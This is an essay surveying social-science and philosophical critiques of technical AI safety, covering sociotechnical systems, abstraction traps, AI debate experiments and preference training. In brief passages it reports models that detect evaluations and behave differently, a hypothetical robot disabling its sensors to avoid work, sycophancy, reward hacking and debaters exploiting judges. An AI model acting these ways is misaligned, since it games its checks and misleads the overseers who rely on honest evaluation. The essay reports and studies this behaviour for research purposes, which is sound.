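# Social-science critiques of engineering-led AI safety

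## Technical AI safety, the social sciences and the charge of instrumental treatment

Social-science critics of engineering-led artificial intelligence (AI) safety argue that its researchers treat society as a source of data, a set of variables or an obstacle, and misjudge the risks of AI as a result. This is the charge of instrumental treatment, which means considering social matters only so far as they serve or hinder a goal already set in technical terms. The arguments come from sociology and science and technology studies (STS), but also from philosophy and from within engineering.

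### What technical AI safety works on

Technical AI safety is research that tries to prevent harm by changing, testing or monitoring AI models and the software around them. An AI model is a program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Much of the work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the values its designers intend. Much of the dispute is about whose goals or values the system should follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines alignment more broadly, by human intentions, values or norms that may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

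The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give a good overview of the daily work of technical AI safety in *What Is AI Safety?*. Some researchers shape a model's behaviour directly, either by filtering dangerous material out of its training data or by preference training, which adjusts the model using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Others study robustness, which is whether a model still behaves safely when its inputs change or an attacker tampers with them. They first write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and then they attack. Evaluators measure what a model can do and how readily it produces harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Because behaviour can mislead, interpretability researchers also examine the computations inside the model. Because people will struggle to supervise systems that know more than they do,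 some researchers test arrangements such as debate, in which a model defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person judges which one won.

Evaluation has become harder because some models now detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The third-party evaluator Apollo Research saw so much of this in its tests of Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 that it concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem among the field's urgent ones.

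The limits of the field's scope matter more for the critique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts risks by what drives them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and the plan covers only the first two. In misuse, a user sets out to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm it did not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

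### What sociologists and STS scholars study

Sociologists start roughly from structural risks, since they study how people organise work, authority, status and inequality. They have studied machines since the discipline began. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, recalls that Max Weber asked how factory production and bureaucracy remade authority, and that W. E. B. Du Bois documented in 1902 how automation displaced Black craftspeople and eroded their civic standing. A more recent example is Sarah Brayne's ethnography, a study by long first-hand observation, of the Los Angeles Police Department. Brayne found that predictive policing software changed how officers used their discretion, widened the surveillance of marginalised communities and insulated its users from accountability, effects that a test of the software's accuracy would not detect.

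STS is the social study of how people make, use and contest science and technology. In one classic study, Wiebe Bijker asked why some early bicycle designs survived and others vanished, and found part of the answer in arguments over women's new freedom to travel and young men's taste for daredevil riding. STS scholars call this the social construction of technology. Chen and Metcalf explain in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that the phrase means funding, peer review, labour conditions and the like both enable research and limit it, not that scientists make knowledge up.

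The central concept is the sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in practice. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, use the example of a car. They argue that engineers alone cannot design a safe car, because its safety also depends on the fragility of different bodies, the limits of drivers' attention, the social dynamics of driving and the law. When designers fitted seat belts and crash-test dummies to the average male frame, women died at much higher rates. The belts may have met their specification, but it did not cover the right range of people.

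The term "sociotechnical" comes from research on a coal mine. After the Second World War, the mine's owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, and researchers from London's Tavistock Institute tried to find out why they had not. The machines had broken up small, stable teams whose members were paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the miners lost the pride and rivalry that had motivated them. The results of an AI system can also depend on how people work. At Duke University Hospital, a program called SepsisWatch uses machine learning to help staff spot sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to detect. Its designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output. Chen and Metcalf credit the system's success in part to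 that unplanned labour.

### Three senses of "instrumental"

Critics use the word "instrumental" for three different things, and an answer to one of them may leave the others standing.

Some critics object that engineers frame the questions and give social scientists a service role, supplying the data or methods for reaching a goal already set. Irving and Askell's 2019 call for social scientists to run experiments with human judges is one example. The use of preference data is another. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology and found that 75 treated alignment as optimising a model against preferences. The availability of preference data shaped that work, which used people's ratings as a proxy for the values, morals and norms behind them. Across all 281 papers, researchers often failed to define whose norms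 they meant.

A service role can be legitimate, as it is for statisticians in medicine. It becomes a problem when the question itself is wrong, because a specialist brought in to answer it has little standing to say so. A flawless survey of raters, for example, does not show whether they were the right people to ask. Some researchers instead complain that AI safety does not want even their services. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said the field had yet to accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation.

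Engineers can also represent society as a quantity in a design. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in research on self-driving cars. Engineers may represent the human driver in the next lane as a disturbance in a dynamical system. The car's planner predicts what that driver will probably do and chooses a manoeuvre, such as an assertive lane change. If the driver does something outside the expected range, a separate safety criterion takes over, based on which states the car could end up in. This is sensible engineering, but the objection is that the model cannot represent the option of building something else. Self-driving cars will alter traffic, roads and even infrastructure, but most technical research adds those effects as "features to be modeled" and does not ask whether such cars should become the dominant form of transport.

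In the remaining sense, institutions and publics matter only because they help or hinder a technical aim, such as keeping control of AI. The evidence here is more mixed. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and also want effective governance, but the reason they stress is that shared standards could stop competing developers from cutting back on safety. They set structural risks aside because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly provide. Bengio and colleagues added a fourth pillar, societal resilience, to the Singapore document's existing three of risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough. They describe the task as preparing and "hardening" societal systems.

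Hardening a hospital or a power grid seems only partly instrumental, because the purpose is to protect the people who depend on it, which is a social end. A narrow scope is also weak evidence of instrumental treatment, since any research plan has to have limits. A better test is whether an institution would still be valued if it made no difference to the technical aim. If a public consultation didn't change the odds of losing control of a model, then on a purely instrumental view it was a waste of time. Many of the critics would say that people's influence over the systems they live with is worth having anyway, and may be part of what "safe" means.

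### Two complaints that sound similar

AI safety research does not ignore society, or at least no longer does. Bengio and colleagues, in the February 2026 international report, devote chapters to labour markets, human autonomy and societal resilience, and they recognise a class of "systemic risks" that arise when AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures. The Singapore priorities include real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health. The charge concerns the place society has in safety researchers' explanations, so counting how often they mention it cannot settle the matter. For Chen and Metcalf, the social is integral to any account of why a system succeeds or fails, so adding a chapter on it afterwards does not answer their criticism.

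The charge of instrumental treatment also differs from the dispute over present and future harms. One side of that dispute says that attention to speculative catastrophes, above all existential risk (human extinction or an irreversible collapse of humanity's prospects), diverts money and talent from harms that AI already causes. The other side replies that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two camps are, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. This is a real divide, but co-authorship doesn't measure how either camp treats society.

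Whether researchers study present harms or catastrophic risks does not determine whether they treat those harms instrumentally. For example, Andrus and colleagues warn that work on algorithmic fairness may handle loan decisions and pretrial detention as the same problem, despite the differences between banks and courts. Sociotechnical analysis can also address catastrophe, which Chen and Metcalf expressly include among the harms it should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini separately reject the idea that AI safety is only about catastrophic risk and the idea that it is a branch of safety engineering. The engineering conception could unite researchers who study present harms with those who study catastrophic risks, and still exclude work that prevents harm by other methods, such as moral philosophy or proposals for licensing.

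### Who the critics are

"Social science" is a loose label for the critics. Vallor, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are philosophers. *AI Development for the Public Interest* has several authors who worked in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, and one who belonged to a centre there that works on AI safety. Dobbe (2025) and Kroll and colleagues (2026) argue from system safety, the engineering discipline that controls hazards across a whole system, including its organisations and operators.

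Sociologists also differ among themselves. Some follow Weber and look for rationalisation, some follow Du Bois and look for inequality, and others apply Erving Goffman's studies of face-to-face interaction to how trading algorithms queue, compete and deceive. They disagree about using AI in their own research. Christopher Bail simulates political polarisation with it, while Nelson welcomes some AI tools but sees a strong case for refusing companies' proprietary models altogether. Many STS scholars insist that a system is already sociotechnical inside the laboratory. Chen and Metcalf accept this but still separate the periods before and after deployment, because regulators need the distinction.

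The critics also differ in how hostile they are. Chen and Metcalf consider technical fixes necessary but not sufficient. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up a harsher claim, from Gebru and Torres, that framing misaligned AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability. Chen and Metcalf make power one of their three basic questions about any technology, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini place much research on power and legitimacy outside AI safety because, they argue, it is not about reducing harm.

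### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

- 2019: Selbst and colleagues describe abstraction traps, errors that come from leaving part of the social setting out of the formal description of a problem. Irving and Askell invite social scientists into AI safety, and Sloane and Moss diagnose a social-science deficit in AI.
- 2021: Andrus and colleagues apply the abstraction traps to AI safety and two neighbouring fields.
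- 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. In the months before it, Lazar and Nelson, in Science's *AI safety on whose terms?*, call the prevailing technical agenda inadequate, and Vallor and Luger object to the government's reliance on technical experts.
- 2024: Ahmed and colleagues publish a study of the field's epistemic culture, the shared practices by which a community produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge. Chen and Metcalf complain that policymakers and companies use "sociotechnical" too loosely.
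- 2025: The first International AI Safety Report appears in January, Google DeepMind's safety plan in April, and Roytburg and Miller's study of the two camps in December.
- 2026: The second international report narrows its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the first had covered. The Singapore priorities gain their resilience pillar in July. In November, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that many risks may emerge from competition, institutional responses and feedback loops in societies of people and AI, and that alignment should complement political measures without replacing them.

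At the end of 2026, AI systems work as agents that plan, write and run software, act on the web and pass tasks to other agents with little human oversight. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also use them to test and supervise other AI systems, and Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore document that this may leave human operators struggling to verify the oversight itself.

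## The case for treating safety as an engineering problem

Engineers can accept much of what sociologists say about technology and still argue that AI models need specialists of their own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model can fail badly even when the institutions around it are good.
2. Researchers can isolate many of these failures, measure them and test remedies.
3. The worst failures might be irreversible.
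4. So they deserve specialists.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives two examples of failures that arise in the model. Models that have gone through preference training often tell users what they want to hear, and models trained further on examples of insecure code can start to misbehave in many different settings. A hospital with an honest supplier, rested staff and a vigilant regulator could still end up with a model that has one of these faults. Better institutions might catch the fault sooner, but someone would still have to work out why it arises and how to remove it.

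The insecure-code failure is also easy to isolate. A researcher can train one copy of a model on the faulty code and another on sound code, then ask both the same questions, but nobody can rerun a labour market to make a similar comparison.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in 2016, did much to establish this way of working. It used a cleaning robot as its example, whereas earlier discussion had dwelt on superintelligent machines. The robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded only speed, or switch off its own vision so that it found no mess to clean. It might also try something dangerous while learning, cope badly with an unfamiliar building, or go wrong because its supervisors had too little time to check its work. The paper turned each of these failures into a problem that people could study by experiment.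 Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but confined the paper to accidents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since limited its scope in a similar way. It sets out technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, though it also warns that AI could destabilise society in other ways.

The urgency comes mostly from the premise about irreversibility. Societies usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents, but if people permanently lost control of a highly capable AI system, they could not try again. Insiders disagree about how likely this is, and some have become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, cut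 an estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. But 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so the case for specialists doesn't depend on the higher estimates.

AISI has announced the first 60 grants of a programme that brings its total support for alignment research to £27 million, but specialists do not yet agree on what kind of problem alignment is. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said in an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, that it might be a security problem, with an adversary to defeat, or a search for training methods that converge on good behaviour.

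All three premises seem right, but they support only a modest conclusion. They don't show that technical work is enough, what share of the money it should get, or that the specialists should all be engineers. Calling flattery a failure, for example, requires a judgement about what users ought to get from a model, and measuring the model can't provide it.

### People standing in for machines

Irving had already argued, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), that some of the specialists should be social scientists. Irving and Askell, who both worked at the AI company OpenAI, started from the view that nobody can write human values down as simple rules, so developers would have to ask people many questions and train a model on the answers. But people answer badly when they lack knowledge or time, or are biased. Irving and Askell wanted the answers that people would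 give without those limits, and they treated debate as one way of getting closer to those answers.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In Irving and Askell's example, the systems debate where to go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought of passports beforehand. If both systems are good at predicting which arguments will win, a single exchange is also evidence about all the others they might have had. Irving and Askell hypothesised that the best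 way to win would be to give true, useful answers.

Debate could also lead to worse verdicts. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out should reach better verdicts, but one who likes to hear a prejudice confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, and did not know whether people are above it.

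The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a real debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters, one honest and one lying, in front of a human judge. The experiment would need no machine learning, and researchers could later apply the lessons to AI debaters. It would need careful design to ensure that the experimenter knows the right answer, the wrong answer is plausible, and the debaters know more than the judge.

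Their own informal trials show how easily such a test goes wrong. In one game, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won by pinning the liar down to smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed, though a machine might not. In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question and so believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding.

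These are problems of experimental design, and the invitation to social scientists reflected that. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which announced the paper, listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as adjacent fields. Sociology, anthropology and STS were not on the list. The list was open-ended, so it did not quite exclude them, but Sloane and Moss called for a different kind of research that year, qualitative work. Irving and Askell also wrote mainly about the values of one person, because they thought this was hard enough already, though they noted that the right move in a trust game can vary between communities.

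There were also few openings. A computational cognitive scientist estimated in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that there were perhaps zero to two jobs a year for people with roughly a doctorate in a quantitative field who could also program.

### What the debate experiments found

AI systems can now debate in natural language, so researchers have tested human judges with them directly. They usually compare debate with a lone adviser who argues for one answer and is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

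Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false answer to judges who had been right, about half of whom gave up the correct answer. Debate had a clear advantage of 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance.

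A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people on less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing, while a lone adviser made no significant difference. Groups did better when the researchers combined their members' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

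Neither team trained its debaters to win. That is a serious gap because Irving and Askell wanted to know how people judge debaters who are as good as possible, and they worried most that experiments would lead people to approve a method that later fails. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested 369 judges and found that rhetoric designed to exploit biases moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

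Researchers have begun to bring debate back to machine learning, often with a weaker AI model in place of the human judge, and the results are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate made one AI judge, GPT-5.2, more accurate (84.8% to 90.4%) and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, much less accurate (72.3% to 47.5%). In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate to help weak judges score a stronger model's answers during training. It helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which training by debate reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

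This record supports Irving and Askell's main point better than it supports debate. Whether debate works depends on who is judging, what they already believe and how the researchers combine the judges' verdicts, and nobody could have worked that out from the algorithm alone.

### Using social science for a set purpose

Critics could still object that this gives social science a service role. The natural defence is that applied work normally has such a role. Aircraft makers employ psychologists to find out which cockpit displays pilots misread, and few people think this demeans psychology. Irving and Askell say their goal is "engineering rather than science", because most social science tries to understand people as they are, whereas an alignment project can train its judges or drop those who give poor data. They add that the project still needs science to find out whether such measures work.

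The defence is a good one, and the social scientist's role is less servile than it sounds, because their findings can end a project. Irving and Askell wanted negative results too, since early evidence that a method fails would leave time to try another or to slow dangerous development through policy.

A cockpit psychologist knows what counts as misreading an altimeter, but there is no such standard for values. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists ways human judges might introduce "systematic error into a training signal", from limited attention to "moral blind spots". Someone has to decide which moral views are blind spots, and which judges give data poor enough to be dropped. Irving and Askell warn that such a filter could introduce its own bias. Another AISI document, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, fits the service role closely because it lists cognitive science among the kinds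 of evidence for a technical safety case and treats "human input" as a gap for researchers to cover.

The newer work is broader. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, argues that human judgement matters at every stage of alignment, from choosing the training data to supervising the finished system. It names five bottlenecks in human supervision, one of which is "plural and contested values". The word "bottleneck" implies that disagreement is an obstacle. But in their workshop proposal, the same group also raises questions about the goal itself, namely what the target of alignment should be and how dealing with AI changes people's values. They expect anthropologists in the audience.

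### Critch's dissent from inside the field

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who has followed debates about existential risk for some fifteen years, argued against the idea that technical safety work can be separated from its social context. He argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. An obedient AI system will help someone who wants to build a dangerous one, and a truthful system will answer that person's questions truthfully. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers build the next model faster. Critch adds that safety advances almost always speed up AI development, since companies can sell a system that does what users want. He concludes that researchers need an explicit model of the society that will receive their work.

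This is consistent with the premise that failures can be isolated, since a researcher can still find a fault in one model and fix it. But Critch argues that the fix will be used outside the laboratory, so success in the laboratory is weak evidence that the world has become safer.

One reply is that Critch describes cases where alignment succeeded and something else went wrong. Someone who thinks unintended goals are a much bigger danger than obedience to the wrong people can still expect work on obedience to help on balance, even if it speeds up development. The disagreement is then about which danger is larger. Critch's examples don't settle that, though they show that the answer depends partly on facts about companies and governments, which a purely technical researcher has no particular way of knowing.

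It is less clear whether Critch escapes the charge of treating society instrumentally. Nearly all the examples end with someone building unsafe AI, and society matters in them because it determines whether that happens. In discussion, though, Critch named human flourishing as the main thing AI should serve, a much wider aim than survival and one that could include people's say over how they live. The aim is therefore not narrowly instrumental, but the argument mostly is. Critch wants engineers to predict society better but does not ask them to let society choose which questions they work on.

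### A sociologist who takes the warnings as given

The sociologist Volker Schmidt of the National University of Singapore takes experts' warnings about AI as given, including the risk of human extinction, but sees little reason to expect politics or ethics to contain such dangers. KeAi's *Taming AI with morals?* (2025), the publisher's summary of Schmidt's article, gives the main reasons. Legislation may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. Effective rules would need worldwide agreement and enforcement, which rivalry between states makes unlikely, and people can already download AI models for free. Moral norms differ between traditions, lack reliable enforcement and can inflame conflicts. Schmidt also draws on sociological systems theory, which sees modern society as a set of separate systems, such as law, politics and the economy, each following its own logic. On this view, a state cannot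 steer society as a whole because it is only one of these systems and is itself fragmented.

Schmidt may be too pessimistic. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and enforced the agreement fairly well. But those chemicals came from a limited number of factories, and a published AI model is far easier to copy.

Schmidt's reasons also count against the conclusion that technical safety is the only hope left. Someone has to adopt a technical safeguard, pay for it and keep it switched on, and a person who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards. States that cannot agree on a law are unlikely to agree on a compulsory safety standard, however good the engineering behind it.

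## How social questions become inputs to a technical design

Technical safeguards depend on people, so engineers need to account for those people in their designs. Critics object to how engineers usually do this. They set a goal in technical terms, look for the social facts that bear on it, and convert those facts into a form the design can use. They leave out whatever they can't convert, and nothing in the finished system shows that it is missing.

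### Three relations between disciplines

Which disciplines take part, and on what terms, partly determines what drops out. The social scientists Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys published a study of those terms in 2008. They spent eighteen months studying three fields that bring natural scientists or engineers together with social scientists or artists, interviewing and observing the people who worked in them. Their ten case studies included climate research centres in Britain and the United States, three IT companies that employed ethnographers, and an art-science laboratory in Western Australia.

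Barry, Born and Weszkalnys argued that interdisciplinary work takes more forms than the usual picture of integration, in which two disciplines merge their ideas into something new to both. Often one discipline has a service role. In other cases the relation is antagonistic, because researchers cross the boundary out of dissatisfaction with what the established disciplines take for granted. An ethnographer at a software company might have a service role when reporting which buttons customers fail to find, and an antagonistic one when arguing that the company has misunderstood what its customers are trying to do.

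AI safety was not among the study's three fields, so the study provides terms for describing the dispute but no evidence about who is right. The terms are still useful because an invitation to collaborate can sound like integration but turn out to be service.

Sloane and Moss suspected something similar in *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), a short comment that cites Irving and Askell's invitation. They saw technologists turning to social scientists for help with ethics, safety and alignment, and urged the technologists to use the full range of the social sciences, including qualitative methods such as interviews and long observation. This matters to the charge because numbers are easiest to feed into a design, so a preference for quantitative methods also affects which social facts get in. Suppose a city wants to know how tenants feel about software that screens rental applications.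 A survey of applicants could give an approval rate to the nearest per cent. Interviews might reveal that some tenants, whom the survey would miss, have stopped applying to any building that uses the software.

Interviews could show that the approval rate was the wrong number to collect, even though a design eventually needs numbers and an engineer can't set a threshold from interviews.

### Five abstraction traps

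Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. This practice, called abstraction, is essential for building large programs. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that it misleads when the goal is social, such as fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or a hiring process, not of the software inside it. They wrote as participants in fair machine learning, which tries to build models that treat people fairly, and they called most of the field's papers excellent on their own terms. Their main example is the programs that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will fail to return to court.

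The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. A risk assessment program may come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses certain score thresholds. But the program only advises the judge, who makes the decision. Suppose it recommends detention for 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. Judges follow all of those recommendations, but they also detain 10% of the Black defendants whom the program would release. The detention rate is then 28% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, even though the program recommended the same rate for both.

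Selbst and colleagues recommend what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, which means planning for the machines and the people around them together. They suggest drawing the model's boundary around at least one social element as well as a technical one, without expecting it to include everything, and stating clearly which parts of the system any guarantee covers.

Programmers also prize code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this by sorting problems by type of task. Predicting who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee are all classification problems, so a single fairness method seems to suit all three. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap. One method may assume that the data describe people accurately, and another that the groups are alike in the relevant respects. Each assumption holds in some places and fails in others,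 and may even hold in one court but not in another. They draw a parallel with the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or meter and pay for the electricity.

The formalism trap concerns the definition of fairness. ProPublica journalists showed that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had unequal error rates across racial groups. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. When two definitions conflict, there is no mathematical way to choose between them, because the right choice depends on the setting. An employer screening résumés may not mind letting some weak candidates through, since an interview follows, whereas a false alarm in a criminal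 court keeps someone locked up.

Some aspects of fairness may not fit any formula. An employer who fires a worker because of race breaks the law, while firing the same worker for another reason may be legal. The worker loses the job either way, so a measure based only on outcomes would give the same result in both cases. People also dispute and revise what fairness means through elections, lawsuits and campaigns, so a designer who writes one definition into code takes a side. Researchers who agree on a formula and find that their system satisfies it may wrongly conclude that they have solved the original problem, rather than replaced it with one that a computer can solve.

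A new tool also changes how the people around it behave, and overlooking this is called the ripple effect trap. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company has intruded on their work. Defendants may also adapt. The questionnaire that COMPAS partly relied on included a question about how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and a defendant who guesses its purpose has a strong reason to lie. If the designers assumed honest answers, such lies make the scores wrong.

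A new technology can even change an institution's aims. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven accepted reasons for punishing people, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A program that predicts reoffending is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people locked up, and courts may come to favour that aim because the program gives them a number for it. A new machine can also become part of an existing conflict. When the sociologist Steve Barley watched two similar hospitals install CT scanners, radiologists and technicians were already struggling over status, and they began to fight about the scanner too.

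The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. An engineer who starts with a risk model and accounts for more of its social context at each step may end up with a very good model, but will never ask whether a model is needed. If the aim is to hold fewer people before trial, a court could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, without using risk scores. Selbst and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, asking whether to build anything before asking how. Where a legislature has already required a tool, as Pennsylvania did for sentencing, designers can go straight to the remaining questions.

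The traps are more useful as questions than as objections. Every model leaves something out, so pointing to an omission proves little until someone shows that including it could change the decision, as including the judges could in the example above. Selbst and colleagues also claim that when designers know too little about a setting, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a judge's unaided guess is also an approximation, and often a biased one. They are more convincing when they tell researchers to compare a tool with the existing human process and to run a pilot study before using it widely.

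### How three fields inherited their dangers

Selbst and colleagues described the traps in their work on fairness. Andrus and colleagues extended them to AI safety and to research on robots and other automated systems that operate around people. They also asked why these fields differ so much in what they treat as a social problem, and offered a historical explanation.

AI safety grew out of the fear that researchers might build a machine too capable to control, so the danger most associated with it is extinction. Its researchers responded by forecasting what AI would be able to do and by using ideas from game theory to try to match a system's objective to people's own. Fair machine learning grew out of data mining, and investigations such as ProPublica's gave it much of its urgency. Its main concern is inequality, which its researchers address with a set of fairness criteria. Robotics began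 with machines that technicians operated from a distance, and it took some of its methods of proof from fields such as aerospace. Its main concern is accidents, which engineers address by proving that a system will stay out of certain states.

All three fields expanded their technical analysis to include people, but each focused mainly on the danger it was already concerned with. If a city buys software to dispatch its ambulances, an AI safety researcher might ask whether the software's objective matches what the city wants, a fairness researcher whether poor districts wait longer, and a control engineer whether a surge in calls could leave part of the city without cover. But if the software makes small ambulance stations look inefficient and the city closes them, the most important effect may be one that none of these questions covers.

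Andrus and colleagues offer an interpretation of history, not a measurement, and say they did not try to cover each field's whole agenda. Their account of AI safety dates from 2021. Much of the field's work now concerns chatbots and agents that people use every day, which gives researchers more chances to notice ordinary social effects. As a remedy, Andrus and colleagues want graduate students to train in something like a medical or legal clinic, with real clients and long contact with a setting, because they doubt that lectures on ethics would teach anyone to see what a model has left out.

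In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, several of the same researchers (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) identified the distinctive idea of AI safety as the view that a well-designed system should start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. They found this elegant because it "sidesteps a potentially fraught appraisal" of which values are at stake, leaving the system to learn what matters to people so that the designer doesn't have to decide.

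### Preference training step by step

Preference training applies a version of this idea. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people compare a model's answers to the same prompt. If several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Finally, the developer trains the original model further so that its answers score higher.

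The standard way to get from comparisons to scores is a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores, or rewards, of answers A and B, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 90% when A scores 2.2 points more than B. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices.

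Now suppose that raters disagree. In an illustrative case, 70% of raters choose A nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose it one time in ten. A then wins 66% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66). The formula converts this rate into a reward gap of ln(0.66/0.34), which is coincidentally also about 0.66.

If the developer had fitted the two groups separately, the gap would have been about 2.2 in favour of A for the majority and 2.2 in favour of B for the minority. A gap of 0.66 describes neither group. The developer would have found the same gap if every rater chose A 66% of the time, or if 66% of raters always chose A and the rest never did. The developer therefore can't tell from the gap whether a society is deeply divided or shares a mild preference.

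Collecting more comparisons would only make the 66% figure more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one stable preference and assumes that this noise averages out in a large enough sample. Other researchers can't easily undo the pooling later, because the available datasets do not reliably record which rater made which choice. The datasets also tend not to record how long raters had been working or what they had just read. Some of the disagreement may come from fatigue or distressing material and have little to do with values.

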